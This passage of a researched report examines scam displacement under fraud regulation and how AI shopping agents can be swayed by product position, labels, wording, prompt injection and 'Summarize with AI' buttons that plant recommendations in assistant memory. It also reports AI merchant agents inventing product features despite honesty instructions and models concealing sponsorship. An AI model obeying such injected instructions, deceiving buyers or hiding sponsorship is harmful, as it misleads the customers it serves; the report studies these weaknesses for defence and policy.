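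The EU plans to make online platforms cover some fraud losses. Under a reform that negotiators agreed in November 2025 (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*), payment firms will have to refund more victims. They can then recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it (Linklaters, *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*). A parliamentary committee voted on the text in May 2026, and the rules should apply about 21 months after official publication (Ecovis, *Consumer Protection Regulation*, 2026). They therefore can't take effect before early 2028.

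This liability starts only when the platform learns of a scam, so it gives the platform a reason to remove scams quickly but no reason to look for them. The European Commission's separate case against Meta could partly address this. In its preliminary findings, the Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers and exchange warnings with banks.

Full liability would be far more expensive for platforms. Meta's staff estimated that rules making it responsible for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion. If verifying advertisers cut those losses by 29%, Meta would save up to $2.7 billion. Verifying every advertiser in the world might cost much more, $9.9 billion, but verifying only those who advertise in Europe and Britain would be cheaper.

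In the US, the nonprofit Check My Ads is campaigning for the SAFE Platforms Act, a model bill that individual states can adopt, according to *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026). The nonprofit wants platforms to verify advertisers before running their ads. If only some states adopted such a law, scammers could still advertise in the others.

### Do attackers stop or move?

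After Taiwan began requiring verification, many scammers didn't need to change their plans because they had already chosen several countries for each ad. When an advertiser failed the check in Taiwan, Meta's system automatically showed the ad more often elsewhere. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, and a document from March 2025 acknowledged that the harm moved too. The 29% fall in scam ads in countries with verification therefore doesn't show how much the worldwide total fell. Meta's staff concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless the company enforced it everywhere.

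Some UK fraud may have moved as well. Losses to scams involving payments abroad, which the refund rules don't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the £39 million increase had all moved from domestic payments, the real reduction would be £34 million instead of £73 million. After payment firms' extra costs, the policy would have lost £10–22 million a year. Frontier thinks some displacement is likely but couldn't measure how much. It also expects domestic scams would have grown without the rules, in which case the rules prevented more than £73 million.

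Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose even more, from about £59 million to £153 million. But they had been growing since early 2023, well before the refund rules began. Frontier's main figures also already include many of these payments, so subtracting the whole increase from the £73 million would count some losses twice.

Attackers seem to switch when they have an alternative that works almost as well. Dealers in phone verifications stopped offering Russian numbers after Russia banned third-party registrations, but they kept selling numbers from other countries. Pharmacies changed banks. Counterfeit software sellers had fewer alternatives, because their opponents pursued each new account and customers didn't want to pay in other ways.

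Forcing attackers to move can still reduce the number of attacks if moving costs them enough. Suppose a scammer makes $9 per attempt in one country and could make $4 in another. Closing the first market sends the scammer to the second, but adding a cost of $5 per attempt there makes that market unprofitable too. To tell whether attackers have stopped or moved, regulators need to add up losses across countries and payment methods. A platform could track the advertisers it rejects in one country and count the ads they run elsewhere.

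Displacement may also push other governments to act. Meta's staff warned in briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg that if stricter rules in one country worsened fraud in others, those countries' regulators would probably crack down too.

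## What changes when AI agents choose what to buy

A shopping agent is an AI system that looks for products for a customer. Some agents only recommend a product, while others also place the order and pay. Almost every business that sells online can gain by influencing these agents, so ordinary companies try to do it as well as criminals.

An ad reviewer can approve every ad it sees, but an agent usually picks one product from several, so a seller gains by looking slightly better than its rivals. The agent may also read pages from anywhere on the web, including pages by people with no account for a platform to ban. And if the agent pays, the seller gets the money at once, whereas a scam advertiser still has to persuade someone after the ad passes review.

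Sellers with access to the AI model that a buying agent uses can also test their submissions on it privately. They pay only for computing and risk no account, whereas testing two versions of a submission against a gatekeeper can cost thousands of dollars if every attempt needs a new account. Private tests won't exactly match a real agent's behavior, because the agent also has its developer's instructions and the customer's preferences.

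For now, AI influences far more purchases than it makes. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose products, but that agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Still, agent orders are growing rapidly. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that, among shops using the company's fraud-prevention service, agents placed 197 times as many orders over the Thanksgiving weekend as in the 2025 peak season.

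AI recommendations are already valuable. On Cyber Monday, visitors who reached US shops through an AI service were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors and brought in 103% more revenue per visit, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Some of these visitors had probably decided to buy before they asked the AI, so the recommendations may have caused only part of the difference.

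### Persuasion and deception

Businesses have long used search-engine optimisation, changing their websites to rank higher in search results. Doing the same for AI answers is called generative engine optimisation. Some of it helps everyone, such as publishing prices and stock levels in a form that agents can read, which Forter advises shops to do.

It is harder to say when such changes become an attack, because two customers can reasonably want different headphones, whereas a loan applicant either deserves the loan or doesn't. An invented award and a hidden instruction to recommend a product are plainly deceptive. A true statement that a product is a best-seller gives the agent useful information. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, and an agent may respond to them differently. Some people would allow any true statement, as they might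 in an ordinary advert. Others would object if the customer would have rejected the agent's choice after learning what influenced it.

An experiment on people complicates the second position. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes research by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose ebooks. They picked sponsored books much more often when an AI actively promoted them than when the books were only placed in search results. But when offered $1 instead of the book, the people the AI had persuaded weren't significantly less likely to keep the book. The AI may have led them to books they liked just as much, although a $1 offer would miss many smaller regrets.

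A shop owner who asks an AI for a more competitive product description could also publish false claims without knowing it. *Toolflation* (2026) cites research in which AI agents acting as merchants were told to beat a rival and claimed features their products lacked, even when told to be honest.

### What moves an agent's choice

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to test what influences agents. Each agent saw a page with eight products in two rows and had to buy one. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, in 500 versions for each of eight product categories. The table shows how often an agent would choose a product after one change, if it originally chose it 10% of the time:

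| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The last row follows from the researchers' estimates. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't substantially reduce its effect, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain list of product data.

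The researchers then asked another AI model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. They ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after it. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the combinations of product and model showed no statistically significant change, while the rest gained between 9 and 23.6 points. A seller who can test privately could keep only the rewrites that work.

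A model update can erase a seller's gains, even if the developer wasn't trying to stop manipulation. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

### When sellers lie

The sellers in that experiment were told to stay truthful. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents against sellers who lied. In this simulated market from Microsoft, customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. Some businesses claimed false awards, invented satisfied customers, spread frightening stories about competitors or used prompt injection.

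Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest injections. But prompt injection often redirected all payments to the dishonest business when the customer's agent ran on GPT-4o or the smaller open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

Every model had a weakness that businesses could exploit without lying. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as responding late, so a business could gain more by speeding up its software than by improving its food. However, the market was static, and neither side learned from earlier purchases.

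A later experiment measured how much persuasive wording is worth. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed AI models two products matched on price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of times the model chooses the product at a price premium of g, the sentence is worth the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½.

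Across 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, the value of a sentence depended heavily on its wording. Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. At the top of that range, a seller could charge $121.40 for headphones otherwise identical to a $100 pair and still win half the choices. The experiment doesn't show how much of this is a mistake, because a true claim about popularity may be worth paying for. The effect of describing the same return rate in two ways is better evidence of a flaw, and the favored wording earned one of the largest premiums.

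The models tested in the 2025 experiments are now old, as are most of those in the 2026 experiment, including GPT-4o. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a newer kind of model that returns a probability for each choice instead of writing an answer. It resisted most of the sentences but responded to the strongest claims about popularity. None of the three experiments tested Muse, the Meta agent that placed 53% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of Black Friday.

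Stronger models did better against obvious lies and hidden instructions, so sellers may rely more on selective truths, which are harder to forbid. Muse's large share also increases the reward for studying a single agent. Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor quoted in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), says bots are "typically more consistent and rational than we humans are". Consistency also makes an agent easier to exploit, because wording that works once will probably work again.

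### Recommendations planted in memory

Some companies have already tried to influence AI assistants in practice. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies put the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A visitor who clicked got a summary of the page, but the click also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complied, it could favour that company weeks later when answering a different question.

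Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools that their makers advertised as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". The customers were real businesses in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but these businesses may have seen the buttons as marketing.

Fifty prompts is a small number, and Microsoft didn't measure whether any of them increased sales. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The findings are good evidence that legitimate companies will try such methods, but not that the methods are profitable.

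### Paid results that agents read

Agents also get information from outside tools, such as a service that compares flights. Many of these tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an AI model send requests to a server and read the replies. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched for advertising on 101,363 MCP servers that anyone could reach without logging in.

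The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 servers, or 0.57%, and received ads from 226 of them. This is a lower bound, because 159,724 other servers required credentials. They also identified 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents and chat apps, but only 10 servers' descriptions mentioned one. Most of the networks served only chat apps and similar software, but sellers seem to have entered the market for ads in tools before many customers did.

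Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many ads were affiliate links, which pay the server's operator a commission when someone buys. Such a link doesn't prove that the operator changed its recommendation, since the operator may have added the link to a product it would have listed anyway.

The operator still has a reason to leave out the "Sponsored" label, which reduced a product's chance of selection by 11–21% in Allouah and colleagues' experiment. US and EU rules require clear disclosure to the user, but even if the server sends the label, the agent's model may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching the label, the advertiser's name and the link's destination to each item in a standard form, so that the app can display them regardless of what the model writes.

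### What a small shift is worth

The profit condition for the other gatekeepers counts attempts and approvals. A seller trying to influence an agent doesn't need a new attempt for each customer, because one product page can affect thousands of choices. Ignoring penalties, it pays when

S × Δ × G > D,

where S is the number of sales that AI decides, Δ is the increase in the product's share of them, G is the profit from an additional sale, and D is the cost of developing the new text.

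Suppose customers buy a million office lamps a month. One seller earns $15 per lamp, and a rewritten description raises its share of AI-decided sales by 4 percentage points, within the range of averages that Allouah and colleagues found:

| Share of sales that AI decides | Sales decided by AI | Additional sales | Additional profit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,150, the share of orders placed by agents on Black Friday | 163 | 6.5 | $98 |
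| 1 in 20 | 50,000 | 2,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 20,000 | $300,000 |

If AI decides only the orders that agents place, the rewrite is barely worth the effort. If it decides one sale in 20, because some customers buy whatever it recommends, the seller earns about four times as much each month as a fraudster who keeps a $7,600 loan, and needs no false identity. A false claim that shifted as many sales would earn just as much until someone exposed it.

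The table covers the case where only one seller rewrites its description. If every lamp maker did so equally well, their shares might return to where they started, as with job applicants who all use the same trick, or they could all end up worse off. Buecheler and colleagues describe an earlier study of AI search assistants in which sellers' attacks discredited competitors, and recommendation rates fell for every product as the attacks spread. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) warns that tool directories could become uninformative if nobody can verify the tools' descriptions.

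### What limits the gain

Refunds reduce the profit from deception, but mainly when the product is very bad. Suppose the lamp seller earns $15 from each lamp a customer keeps and loses $10 on each return. Extra sales are profitable on average if fewer than 60% of those lamps come back. The seller would lose money on lamps that never arrive, but would still profit from lamps slightly worse than a rival's, because most buyers would never know that the agent could have done better.

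Spending limits have a similar weakness. A customer could cap the amount an agent may spend, which would limit what a fake shop could take in one order. But 72% of agent orders on Forter's network were for less than $200, so a $200 cap would leave most purchases open to influence. Google and its partners have developed a payment system that uses digitally signed "mandates" for purchases by agents. In the week of Black Friday, however, 80% of agent orders went through shops' ordinary web pages, where safeguards built into the newer checkout systems don't apply.

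A merchant's reputation may be a stronger limit. The agents in the mock shop responded strongly to ratings, so a seller who wins sales by exaggerating could lose them again when disappointed customers leave reviews. But the same sensitivity makes fake reviews more valuable.

Companies that make AI assistants also have reason to protect customers' trust, since a shopper who gets bad recommendations can switch to another assistant. Microsoft has added defences against planted instructions. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit which found that ChatGPT shows ads below its answers, separate from the generated text. But a company that sells ads inside an assistant faces the same conflict as Meta, because it may profit from a recommendation that doesn't suit the customer. Pouryousef and colleagues also cite tests in which models told to favour sponsors could conceal the sponsorship.

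Retailers have a conflict of interest too. Amazon has blocked some agents, including Muse. Blocking can protect shoppers from a careless agent, but it also protects the retailer's advertising revenue, since ads aimed at people are less useful when an agent does the browsing. Katherine Black, a retail consultant at Kearney, told Marketplace that advertisers might instead bid to be included in an agent's choices, or to offer the lowest price. Competition on price would help customers, but paying for inclusion could recreate the problem with sponsored results unless the agent told customers who had paid.

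Allouah and colleagues suggest publishing a profile of each agent that shows how strongly it responds to position, labels, price and ratings. Customers could use the profiles to choose an agent, and regulators could check whether an update had made an agent easier to influence. Sellers would also learn which changes work best, but those with the most to gain can already find out by running their own tests.
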